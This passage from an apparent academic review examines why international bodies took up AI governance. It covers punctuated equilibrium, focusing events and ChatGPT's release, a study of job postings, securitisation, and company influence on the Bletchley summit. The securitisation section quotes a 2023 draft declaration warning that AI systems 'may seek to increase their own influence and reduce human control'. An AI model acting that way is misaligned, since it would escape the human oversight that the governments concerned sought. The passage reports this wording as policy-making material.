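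They measured each topic's share of an organisation's decisions in a given year, and how much that share rose or fell from the year before. An increase of 100% means that a topic's share doubled, and a fall of 100% means that it disappeared. In a working paper for *Stability and change in international policy-making*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues report, for example, that the African Union's attention to labour issues rose dramatically after 2005, while security almost vanished from the agenda of the Organization of American States.

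A larger study, *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023), covered 13 organisations and nearly 37,000 decisions over the same period. The organisations included the UN, the European Union, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Pacific Islands Forum. People sorted the decisions into topics by hand, whereas a computer had sorted them by keyword for the 2017 study. Most of the 13 agendas again had tall peaks and fat tails.

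The researchers measured friction by ranking the organisations on three features and adding up the ranks. An organisation scored higher if governments kept their national vetoes, if it had more members, and if its members differed more in income, economic size, political system and culture. The index correlated with L-kurtosis at 0.73, so friction statistically accounts for about half of the variation in L-kurtosis between organisations (0.73 squared is 0.53). On the line of best fit, an organisation 20 points higher on the friction index has an L-kurtosis about 0.18 higher.

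This is fairly strong evidence that the theory applies beyond national governments, though 13 organisations is a small sample for a statistical test. It is weaker evidence about consensus voting, because the index combines voting rules with size and diversity. ASEAN decides by consensus, yet it had a less punctuated agenda than the European Union, whose members often decide by qualified majority. Of the three features, voting rules also had the least clear relationship with punctuation in the working paper. Large and diverse memberships may account for much of the effect that people attribute to consensus.

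The UN figures are also mismatched. The 2023 study used decisions of the Security Council, which has 15 members, but measured size by the UN's whole membership. The working paper used resolutions of the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote, and reported that the results held for either body.

### Troops, aid and trade

Joly and Richter applied the theory to what states do abroad. They examined American troops stationed overseas from 1950 to 2015, troops deployed by 26 European countries from 1995 to 2017, and the aid and trade of 23 wealthy countries from 1995 to 2015. They expected more punctuation where governments have more control. A government can plan its aid several years ahead, for instance, but its trade depends on foreign demand and the world economy.

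All the distributions had fat tails. Average L-kurtosis was 0.753 for aid and 0.523 for trade, both far above the 0.123 of a normal distribution. Aid was more punctuated than trade in 17 of the 23 countries, with exceptions including Canada, Norway and New Zealand. Aid that donors plan over several years averaged 0.868, compared with 0.731 for humanitarian aid, which responds to emergencies.

Some of these scores are suspiciously high. Germany and the Netherlands both scored 1.000 for planned aid, as high as agenda B, which changes in only two years out of twenty. A few enormous percentage changes can produce such a score, and these happen easily when the starting amount is small. If a donor increases a country's aid from $10,000 one year to $1 million the next, the rise is 9,900%, although the sum is minor in a national budget. Joly and Richter removed zeros but kept small amounts of aid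 and trade, because any cut-off would have been arbitrary. They acknowledge that this raises the scores and makes them harder to compare with research on domestic budgets. The difference between aid and trade is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, though it could partly reflect how many small sums each category contains.

The study also mostly concerns decisions that one government can make alone. It shows that states change their foreign policies in jumps, but not that they reach agreements with one another in jumps. Joly and Richter's argument about agreements rests on "international friction", their term for the combined resistance within and between countries. Changing a treaty means overcoming both, so it should be harder than changing a national policy or an informal understanding. Their data are consistent with this argument but do not test it directly.

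### What the theory expects for AI

If friction matters in this way, large consensus bodies should respond late to new information about AI and then change their positions considerably. The UN General Assembly, for example, has 193 very different members and in practice adopts most of its decisions by consensus. An invitation-only summit should act much earlier, because the host chooses the guests, can leave out a government that would block the text, and need not ask anyone to ratify it. The governments at Bletchley Park, which included the United States and China, had very different interests, but fewer than 30 countries attended and the declaration committed them to little.

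The prediction about summits is an inference, because Lundgren and colleagues excluded informal groupings such as the G7 and G20 from the 2023 study for lacking the bureaucratic structure of an international organisation. The nearest evidence comes from the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Beyer and colleagues cite research which found that its agenda, much like those of national institutions, stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. A summit may therefore take up AI early but not give it steady attention afterwards.

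When a large organisation does act, its first big step may well be a non-binding declaration. In the 2023 dataset, binding decisions fell from more than 80% of output in the 1980s to 52% after 2000. Only about a tenth of all decisions addressed anyone other than member states and the organisations' own staff. International rules for AI companies would therefore normally need national laws to carry them out, and each legislature would add its own friction.

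Evidence against the theory would include a large consensus body adopting AI measures before smaller groups do, or tightening them a little every year. Continued inaction is harder to interpret because the theory gives no date by which a high-friction body should act. Its defenders can always say that the pressure has not yet built up enough.

AI also fits the model awkwardly because it was new to most of these bodies. Punctuated equilibrium theory explains how an established policy breaks down, and in 2023 there was very little international policy on frontier AI. Because a percentage change from zero cannot be calculated, a study using Joly and Richter's method would leave out the creation of the first international AI programme and begin with its second year.

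### Whether the pattern explains anything

A critic can accept all these findings and still object that a fat-tailed distribution shows only that jumps occur, not why or when. The objection is correct about timing, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the order of the changes. Agenda B's kurtosis would still be 10 if its 20 years were shuffled, whether the two large changes came in consecutive years or 15 years apart. Lundgren and colleagues accordingly describe the method in their working paper as an alternative to predicting individual punctuations.

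Researchers also cannot infer the cause from the pattern alone. Governments might be responding in proportion to wars, financial crises and technical breakthroughs that arrive suddenly. Mixing different kinds of policy can also produce fat tails. Suppose that changes in half of a budget's items have a variance of 1 and changes in the other half have a variance of 9. Even if each half is normally distributed around zero, the combined distribution has a kurtosis of 4.92. A researcher could find "punctuation" in this budget even though no item had ever been stuck.

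Defenders can reply that the theory also predicts larger and more frequent jumps where friction is greater. The American data support this prediction. The inputs did change abruptly, as the critic would expect, but laws and budgets changed more abruptly, so the political process itself probably contributed. The 2017 study of international organisations supports the prediction too, because the pattern also varied with friction within the same organisation over time. Baumgartner and Jones relied on case histories to explain the causes of particular changes. Their original book followed seven issues over many years, including nuclear energy, smoking and pesticides, and traced how images, participants and venues changed.

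The reply explains why some institutions change more abruptly than others, but not when they will change. An advocate could use the theory to decide which body to approach first, but not which year to have a proposal ready. Beyer and colleagues themselves call the literature "still somewhat vague" about what shifts national leaders' attention. Users of the theory mostly borrow Kingdon's idea of windows that open after shocks, such as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

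## The focusing event account, and whether ChatGPT's release was one

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody and did no visible damage, and American nuclear policy had begun to turn against the industry at least five years earlier. Yet people often cite the accident as a shock that changed policy. Anyone who explains policy changes by shocks needs a rule for which events count, because otherwise almost anything that happened shortly before a change can serve as the explanation.

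The American political scientist Thomas Birkland proposed a widely used rule in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) argues that researchers should use the term only for crises and disasters. Symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place, and advocates constantly produce new symbols, so neither gives researchers a clear date from which to measure a change in attention.

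Birkland's definition has five parts.

- *Sudden.* The event happens at a time and place that people can name. Specialists may have expected something like it eventually, but politicians, general reporters and the public did not know when or where it would come.
- *Relatively rare.* If similar events become frequent, they may stop attracting attention.
- *Harmful, or a sign of possible harm.* The event either does damage or reveals that greater damage could follow.
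- *Concentrated.* The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place, so aviation produces more focusing events than road traffic does.
- *Known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.* Officials and companies then have little chance to agree on an explanation before everyone else is discussing the event.

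Birkland adds that an event counts as focusing only if the main actors in the field do not control it. A protest march does not qualify, even if it surprises the public, because its organisers planned it to gain an advantage.

An event that meets these conditions is only a *potential* focusing event. It becomes an actual one if attention follows, which researchers can determine only afterwards. Birkland looked for effects over the next two years. The distinction keeps the theory from being circular, because if "focusing event" meant an event that attracted attention, the claim that focusing events attract attention would be true by definition. A researcher who first lists the potential events can test the claim by counting how many of them leaders ignored.

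### From the event to a response

After an event, groups that want change present it as proof that existing policy has failed, and claim that their own proposal would have prevented the event or reduced its harm. Groups that benefit from existing policy try to limit the discussion. Birkland found both strategies after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil on the Alaskan coast in 1989. Environmental groups testified to congressional committees more often than before, and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil company representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez.

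The nuclear industry, by contrast, was quite willing to discuss the Three Mile Island accident in Congress. Opponents had no visible damage to point to, so the industry could present the partial meltdown as a success in which backup systems had worked as designed. An event with ambiguous harm can therefore help a technology's defenders as well as its critics.

Birkland expects an event to prompt many explanations and proposals at once, most of which soon disappear. Some proposals turn out to be unconstitutional or politically hopeless, and the cost of others becomes clearer as the alarm fades. Campaigners for change therefore have reason to propose as many ideas as they can early on, while their opponents can often win by waiting.

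The last step, learning, is the least reliable. Birkland originally assumed that an event would clarify the causes of a problem and so narrow the debate, but by 2019 he had concluded that this was at best incomplete. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, for example, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties and more funding for school security, which were among the few measures that were within its powers and had enough support to pass. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act before anyone had set up a commission to investigate. Conservative politicians had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

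These cases fit Kingdon's view that advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem. They also suggest that the policy adopted after an event is poor evidence of what the event revealed, since it may mostly reflect the proposals already available. Kingdon thought that events seldom put an issue on the agenda without what he called accompaniments, such as an existing concern or a similar event soon afterwards. The transport specialists he interviewed brought up air accidents only in 1979, after two major crashes within about a year.

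### Which events reach heads of government

Birkland's cases are American, and Congress has authority over tankers in American waters. International leaders must choose among disasters worldwide, most of them outside their control. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, studied how EU heads of government made this choice in the European Council between 1975 and 2012.

Alexandrova compiled a list of 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU. It contained 3,615 disasters that had killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, and 184 terrorist attacks with at least 100 dead or injured. The other 926 entries were armed conflicts, counted once for each year. Alexandrova then searched the official conclusions of the Council's meetings for references to these events. Only 97 appeared, or about 2%. Leaders mentioned 7.2% of the conflicts and terrorist attacks but only 0.5%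 of the disasters.

A statistical analysis of the events since 1988 found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of a mention were nearly ten times as high for violence as for disasters. Among violent events, the odds were about seven times as high if the country was a neighbour of the EU. (These odds follow from the article's regression coefficients, although its text gives far smaller percentages.) An additional 1,000 deaths raised the odds by only about 4% for violence and less than 1% for disasters. Events also competed with one another, so each was less likely to be mentioned in a year with many crises.

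Once an event was on the agenda, the number of deaths no longer significantly affected how much space it received. Events in neighbouring countries received more space, and there was weaker evidence that events in countries that traded more with the EU did too. The Haitian earthquake of January 2010 killed over 200,000 people, and EU foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting about it. The heads of government did not discuss it at their next summit, which dealt entirely with the Greek debt crisis.

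This is strong evidence that harm and publicity are not enough to put an event on an international agenda. It doesn't show what leaders did about the events they mentioned, because a sentence of condolence counted as attention. The databases also left out financial crises and most environmental accidents, so the results mainly concern events that kill people.

An event does not have to be harmful to dominate a summit. Alexandrova found six special meetings at which the whole agenda stemmed from a single event. Most concerned wars or attacks, but one followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. That case is relevant to ChatGPT, whose release was also sudden and famous without being a disaster.

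### ChatGPT's release against the criteria

The table compares the release with two accidents that Birkland studied.

| Condition | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | ChatGPT's release, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes for the public, though AI had been improving for years |
| Relatively rare | Spills recur, but seldom in such a place | The most serious US nuclear plant accident | Product launches are common, but such a reaction was not |
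| Harmful, or a sign of harm | Oil on wildlife and beaches | A partial meltdown without visible damage | No disaster, and much dispute about future harm |
| Concentrated | The Alaskan coast | One power plant and its surroundings | No particular place, and many groups that might lose |
| Known to everyone at once | Yes | Yes | Largely, within days |
| Outside the main actors' control | Yes | Yes | OpenAI chose the date but did not foresee the reaction |

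ChatGPT's release clearly meets the conditions of suddenness and shared knowledge. It can qualify without a disaster, because Birkland's definition includes events that only suggest future harm. But if any suggestion of harm is enough, almost every important invention qualifies, including a new airliner, since its first flight suggests that one may crash some day.

Three Mile Island differed from ChatGPT's release because a safety-critical system had failed, which was direct evidence of what could go wrong. ChatGPT did roughly what its makers wanted. To see it as a warning of catastrophe, people had to reason from what it could do to what a much more capable successor might do, and they could reasonably disagree about each step. According to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, the policy window of 2022 opened before most of the truly harmful large-scale capabilities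 had appeared, so advocates were trying to regulate technology that did not yet exist.

It is also unclear whether the release was outside the main actors' control. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as both a focusing event and a "media event", a term from communication research for a carefully staged occasion that attracts and coordinates public attention. These descriptions conflict if Birkland is right that the main actors cannot plan a focusing event for their own advantage. "Carefully staged" also fits badly with OpenAI's modest announcement of a research preview and with employees' low bets on how many people would try it. OpenAI planned the release but probably not the worldwide reaction, so if the reaction is the event, it was more or less outside the main actors' control.

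### An event, an indicator or a symbol

The best argument for calling the release a focusing event is that attention changed after it. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), leaders and experts played a larger part in public discussion of AI afterwards. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They suggest that the debate has focused more on risk in recent years, and their preliminary findings indicate that academics led it while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

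In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that British policymakers changed their approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to descriptions of AI as a threat to humanity. But the crisis Cheung describes began with several releases in late 2022 and early 2023. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause both came within four months of ChatGPT, and may have been the accompaniments that Kingdon thought a focusing event needs. Comparing the periods before and after November 2022 cannot separate their effects from those of ChatGPT's release.

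Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, also call the launch a focusing event, but argue that it further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. This is closer to Three Mile Island than to the Exxon Valdez. The heads of leading AI companies met the prime minister in Downing Street and signed a statement about extinction, whereas the oil companies had avoided the subject. An industry risks less by openly discussing the dangers of its product when it has no particular accident to answer for, and doing so may give it a say in the response.

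The alternative is to treat the release as a change in an indicator. A government may publish a bad unemployment figure on one day, but the job losses it counts happened over many months. ChatGPT similarly showed millions of people how far AI had come after years of gradual progress. On this view, the only thing that changed on 30 November 2022 was public awareness. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was an earlier, weaker indicator of the same trend and had already attracted some attention.

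The comparison with an indicator is flawed, because an indicator is normally a measurement repeated in the same way so that its readings can be compared. ChatGPT produced no figure, and two officials could use it for an hour and come away with opposite ideas of how quickly AI was advancing.

ChatGPT's release probably best fits Kingdon's category of symbols, which Birkland removed. Kingdon thought that symbols like the CAT scanner rarely start a process, but reinforce an existing concern by giving people a concrete example of something they already sense vaguely. ChatGPT did this for a set of old worries about AI. Its release was a borderline case of a potential focusing event in Birkland's sense.

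Each label leads to different expectations. If the release acted like an accident, attention to AI should have peaked and faded, usually within a couple of years, unless something else happened. If it acted like an indicator, attention should have revived whenever a new model showed further progress. A symbol could last longer than either, but advocates for quite different policies could use it, including those who wanted less regulation. The release is a poor test of Birkland's theory, which is mainly about visible harm, and the AI incidents of 2026 test it more directly.

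### What international organisations did after the release

In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) used job advertisements to find out which organisations took up AI after ChatGPT appeared. Hiring staff commits an organisation to doing some work, whereas newspaper articles and speeches take little effort.

Liu argues that the senior staff of international organisations look for new issues on their own initiative, but choose those that matter to the most powerful member state, because its attention and resources keep the organisation relevant and protect their careers. A new global problem gives them an opening, and that state's priorities determine whether it is worth using. At the Caribbean Development Bank, for example, a former senior official recalled that staff and many member states wanted more projects with the private sector, but Canada was not interested,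 so the idea had great difficulty reaching the agenda. The bank did more and more work on gender equality, which Canada cared about.

The data consist of 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu sorted 3,106 of them by hand into 27 subjects, including AI, and used these to train a language model to sort the rest. A job that involved three subjects counted as one-third of a job in each. Liu then averaged the postings for each quarter to find what share of an organisation's advertised work concerned each subject. Job postings have an advantage over official declarations because organisations write them for applicants and have less reason to use them to impress governments.

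To estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release, Liu used a difference-in-differences design. The method compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a control group that the event should hardly affect. Suppose that exposed organisations raise their share of digital work from 5% to 15%, while the share in the control group rises from 3% to 5%. The exposed group's increase is 10 percentage points, but 2 of these probably reflect a general trend, so the estimated effect is 8 points. Liu's version is a regression:

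focus = constant + β × (exposed × after release) + organisation effect + quarter effect + error

The organisation effect removes lasting differences between organisations, such as a bank and a court. The quarter effect removes anything that influenced all organisations at the same time. β is then the additional change in the exposed group after the release. It measures the effect of the release only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without it. Liu compared them over the four preceding quarters and found no significant difference, which is some reassurance, though four quarters is a short period.

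Liu treated the largest economy in each organisation as its leading member state, and judged that state's priorities by whether it mentioned AI more often in its annual speeches to the UN General Assembly. This produced three groups.

| Group | Number | Examples | Change in focus on telecommunications and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state raised its attention to AI | 48 | European Investment Bank, European Banking Authority | Up about 23.7 percentage points relative to controls |
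| Leading state did not | 73 | United Nations, World Bank, World Health Organization | No significant rise relative to controls |
| Controls, with work remote from AI | 24 | Joint UN Programme on HIV/AIDS, Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | Used for comparison |

Among the 48, the increase was larger where the leading state's economy was further ahead of those of the next most powerful members. If these results are right, the event led to new work only where a powerful state cared about the issue, even though every organisation learned of it at about the same time.

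### How far the result can be trusted

The 23.7 points are questionable because very little of that figure can be AI, which never reached 0.2% of the work advertised across all organisations. Liu had too few AI postings to analyse separately, so Liu merged them with telecommunications, a category that also covers internet and postal services. Liu justifies this by suggesting that organisations may have responded to AI by expanding digital regulation without using the term "AI". That is possible, but the same postings could come from unrelated digital projects. The control group is supposed to remove such trends, but there is little reason to expect a fisheries organisation and a banking regulator to expand their digital work at the same rate.

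Some organisations also seem misclassified. Liu meant to exclude those that already specialised in AI or telecommunications, but the 73 include the International Telecommunication Union. The 48 include the EU's cybersecurity agency and the agency that runs its large border and police databases.

The classification of states matters even more. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu counted them as states that had not made its international governance a priority because, in Liu's view, the United States preferred decentralised regulation and a large role for companies, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly concerned with redistribution to developing countries. Each judgement is defensible, but the United States has the largest economy in the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and many of the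 other 73 organisations. If Liu had counted its speeches in the ordinary way, Liu would have grouped these organisations with those whose leading state cared about AI, and their lack of response would have been evidence against the theory. The United States had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which makes it harder to say that it gave international cooperation on AI little priority.

Given how the three countries are classified, the group of 48 is almost entirely European. The exceptions include the International Criminal Court and the Commonwealth Secretariat. Most of the rest are EU institutions and agencies, which share a legal system and were preparing for the same EU legislation on AI. Liu shows that the result holds when the European Commission is excluded, but the other EU bodies remain in the group. The 48 cases are therefore far from independent, and the apparent influence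 of a leading state may come from the EU instead.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Liu tested, without a control group, whether the 48 organisations departed from their own earlier trend. The estimated jump was 27.8, 21.4 or 10.7 points, depending on which quarters the calculation included. Given the margins of error, none of these is significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. A single posting can also greatly change the result for a small agency that advertises only a few jobs in a quarter. And finding a significant rise in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

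Liu's interviews support the general argument about staff and powerful members, but not the AI result. The 14 interviewees had worked for organisations such as the IMF, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, and none of these is among the 48 whose focus on telecommunications and AI increased.

Liu's evidence on climate change partly answers the objection that only European bodies respond. Some organisations, including the UN, the World Bank and the IMF, had leading states that had become more interested in climate around the negotiation of the Paris Agreement in 2015. The share of climate work in these organisations' new jobs rose by about 27.5 percentage points relative to controls, with no significant rise elsewhere. After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, the share fell by about 26 points in US-led development organisations, but the fall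 of about 9 points across all US-led organisations was not significant. The Paris comparison had only four control organisations, but these estimates suggest that large global bodies can change direction quickly when the leading state's priorities change.

Money does not seem to explain the climate expansion. Liu found that, across 90 organisations, increases in government funds earmarked for climate work did not predict more climate jobs in the following years. This fits the idea that staff anticipate what a powerful member wants before it pays for anything. Staff can also guess wrong, because a powerful state may care about an issue and still want a different organisation to deal with it. In 2023, for example, an American Treasury official urged the IMF to leave climate expertise to others, although the Biden administration supported international cooperation on climate.

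For AI, the safest finding is that the UN, the World Bank and similar organisations did not, on average, noticeably change their hiring in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, so worldwide publicity was evidently not enough. The lack of a powerful backer is a plausible reason, consistent with Alexandrova's finding that European leaders gave more space to events that affected their own interests. But punctuated equilibrium theory also predicts that large, diverse organisations like these will respond slowly, regardless of what the United States wants. Liu collected the job postings between August 2023 and March 2024, which is too early to distinguish organisations that lacked a backer from those that were just slow to respond.

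## Accounts that do without windows: state interests, security framing and company influence

International organisations were working on AI well before ChatGPT appeared. A Council of Europe inventory lists 166 of their AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) cite these figures and survey theories that might explain the initiatives. The theories attribute cooperation to power, shared interests, ideas or pressure from outside government, all of which can operate for years without a policy window. Tallberg and colleagues propose them as lines of research because most studies of global AI governance had so far only described it.

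### Governments cooperate when it pays

Some theorists explain international cooperation on AI by the gains governments can share. AI crosses borders, and a country with loose rules may gain an advantage over stricter ones, which tempts every government to loosen its own. A common standard could leave them all better off, and an international body can make it easier for them to share information and trust each other's promises. Other theorists emphasise power, and expect strong states to shape rules in their own favour and to resist an agreement if a rival stands to gain more from it. In both accounts, a government signs an agreement when it expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

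Britain expected to gain international standing. It had left the EU, which had proposed a comprehensive AI law in April 2021, while Washington and Brussels were trying to make their own rules compatible. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Britain as stuck between them and the summit as a bid for "a seat at the global table". In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Prime Minister Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and he spent much of the rest of the speech appealing to technology companies to invest in the country. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote that a post-Brexit government would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU, though Britain would have less influence outside the bloc.

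The great powers had little to lose by signing the Bletchley Declaration. According to the Lowy Institute article, it made no advance on the recommendation on the ethics of AI that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, had adopted in November 2021. The United States signed but kept its freedom to act. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that Washington did not want to cede much leadership to Britain, and that the American commerce secretary used the summit to announce a US safety institute.

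China gained a place at the meeting, although hawks in Sunak's own party wanted to exclude it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), reports that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China could therefore give its hosts something valuable while conceding little. The testing agreement, which might have required larger concessions, covered ten countries and the EU but not China.

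This account does not explain the summit's timing, because Britain's wish for standing was much older. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee warned that the country could define a role for itself in AI or become "a passive observer". The committee recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), the summit was to develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. Brexit was already under way, but no such summit took place. The wish for standing also does not explain why the eventual summit was about catastrophic risk, since the committee had thought the real risks of AI "far more mundane".

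Defenders of the interest account can reply that states' interests stayed the same while the benefit of acting on them grew. By 2023 leaders in many countries wanted to be seen doing something about AI, and no country had yet claimed leadership on the safety of frontier models. By June the European Parliament was also extending the EU's draft law to general-purpose AI, so a government that wanted to offer an alternative had reason to hurry. Competition with the EU is the stronger part of this reply, because if public excitement about ChatGPT raised the benefit of acting, the interest account depends on the attention that window theories try to explain.

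### Presenting AI as a threat

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. For example, an interior minister might tell parliament that a hostile group could shut down the power grid, and ask for authority to detain suspects without trial. Detention without trial is the exceptional measure, because normal rules forbid it, and parliament is the audience that must accept it. Whether the minister has securitised the issue depends on whether parliament agrees, not on whether the group could really attack the grid. The theory doesn't require a focusing event, because a persuasive speaker can create urgency at almost any time.

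In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning documents and statements by people or bodies with the authority to influence debate. These came from government institutions, technical and scientific organisations, and the media (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and examined how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

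They found that government texts discuss AI in two ways, as a threat or as a risk. Threat-based texts identify an opponent and call for urgent action. Risk-based texts describe harms that might arise from many causes and propose precautions that officials can manage over time. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in that report and "regulation" 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

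Scientists and technical groups mostly presented AI as a danger to all of humanity, a framing that theorists call macrosecuritisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk from May 2023 in this category, and classify it as threat-based because it listed AI alongside nuclear war.

They attribute threat-based language to rivalry between great powers and to the outlook of defence institutions. They think risk-based language comes from administrative bodies that already have regulatory tools and treat new dangers as routine. They also consider whether the president's politics explains the difference, since the threat-based documents mostly dated from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they find too few documents to be sure.

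The following consequences are reasoned expectations rather than measured effects. Threat-based language can justify secrecy and military investment, and encourage a race in which governments take fewer precautions. Risk-based language suits ordinary regulation and international agreement better, although it can make people feel permanently insecure. A measure against a rival may also protect everyone. For example, if the United States makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

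The selection of texts limits what the study can show, even about the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for government documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so they cannot say how often officials spoke of AI in this way. Their totals for the whole corpus give more weight to long reports. The study also covers only what speakers said, not whether audiences accepted it, which securitisation theory requires.

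Applying the results to Britain is harder still. The United States competes with China for leadership in AI and has a large defence establishment with a stake in it. These conditions, on the study's reasoning, favour threat-based language about an adversary, but the British government invited China, the supposed adversary, to the summit. The distinctions between threat and risk, and between national and global danger, are more useful for understanding Britain than the American percentages.

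Better evidence for Britain comes from a draft of the declaration dated 16 October 2023. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that the government had circulated it to the invited countries and wanted them to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". Here the British government was the speaker and other governments were the audience. The audience seems to have accepted only part of the threat. The final text includes the word "catastrophic", but the draft also warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and the final text refers more mildly to unintended problems of control.

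An exceptional measure is harder to find. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak had told the public of risks "which could end our way of life" but still refused to rush into action. The government's AI taskforce, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, was unusual. But according to Ritchie and colleagues, the government first announced it to support growth and AI adoption and turned it towards safety later, so the measure came before the threat that was supposed to justify it.

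Supporters of the theory can answer that Britain securitised AI as a risk, to which testing and monitoring are the appropriate response. This fits the declaration well but weakens the theory, because emergency powers and routine precautions would then both count as success. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves observe that reporting duties like those in Biden's order are normal in aviation and pharmaceuticals and do not require securitisation.

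### Companies that define the problem

AI companies build the models and employ many of the people who understand them, so officials partly depend on the companies to learn what the problem is. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) uses the term "narrative power" for the ability to make one way of discussing AI seem natural. Sunak acknowledged the dependence a week before the summit, when he said that only the developers were testing frontier models and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

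According to the company account, the developers influenced both how the problem was defined and what the response was. Rules for "frontier AI" would apply to a handful of the most powerful models and would not affect most AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The response was voluntary testing, which the companies could accept more easily than licences or legal liability. People outside the companies also promoted frontier regulation. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was the first author of a 2023 paper on it and later co-wrote the history *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

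It is also unclear who first pressed for the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three company heads who visited Downing Street in May argued that Britain could lead one. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised the visitors by raising the risks, and invited them to a summit that the government was already planning. The magazine's sources, two people with knowledge of the meeting, said Sunak asked the executives why they had signed the extinction statement. That statement became public only six days later, so either he knew of it in advance or the sources merged two conversations. Both versions could be partly true, but the case for company influence is stronger if the executives raised the idea of a summit first.

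A sceptic can point out that British governments had preferred light regulation for years. In 2018 the Lords committee considered existing rules sufficient. In a policy paper of July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the government told regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. If Sunak already wanted what the companies wanted, the outcome is not evidence that they influenced him.

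To meet this objection, a defender needs a case in which the government and the companies disagreed. After the companies had promised access to their models, the government asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to copy it. The companies refused. TIME reports that the government dropped the request, and that officials thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. This is good evidence of the companies' bargaining power, but it does not show a complete victory, because officials had realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and the companies agreed not to log those tests. The episode also concerns the terms of access, so it is weaker evidence about who defined the problem.

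### Super policy entrepreneurs: a rival theory or a version of Kingdon's?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* that large technology companies differ from ordinary policy entrepreneurs in three ways: they are prominent in all three streams, they influence every stage of policymaking from agenda-setting onwards, and they work across many policy fields and countries. An oil company, by contrast, mostly concentrates on energy.

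The argument builds on the same team's earlier article about ChatGPT, which added a technology stream, dominated by these companies, to Kingdon's three. A poster by Khanal and colleagues shows how the companies could influence each of the other streams. They affect how people see problems by funding research and sponsoring journalism. They make digital proposals look feasible and cheap because they already own the infrastructure. In politics, they lobby, finance political actors, and exchange staff with governments. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* quotes the article's claim that generative AI may also give companies "a first-mover advantage in framing these issues", because they can use it to detect new policy problems in large amounts of data.

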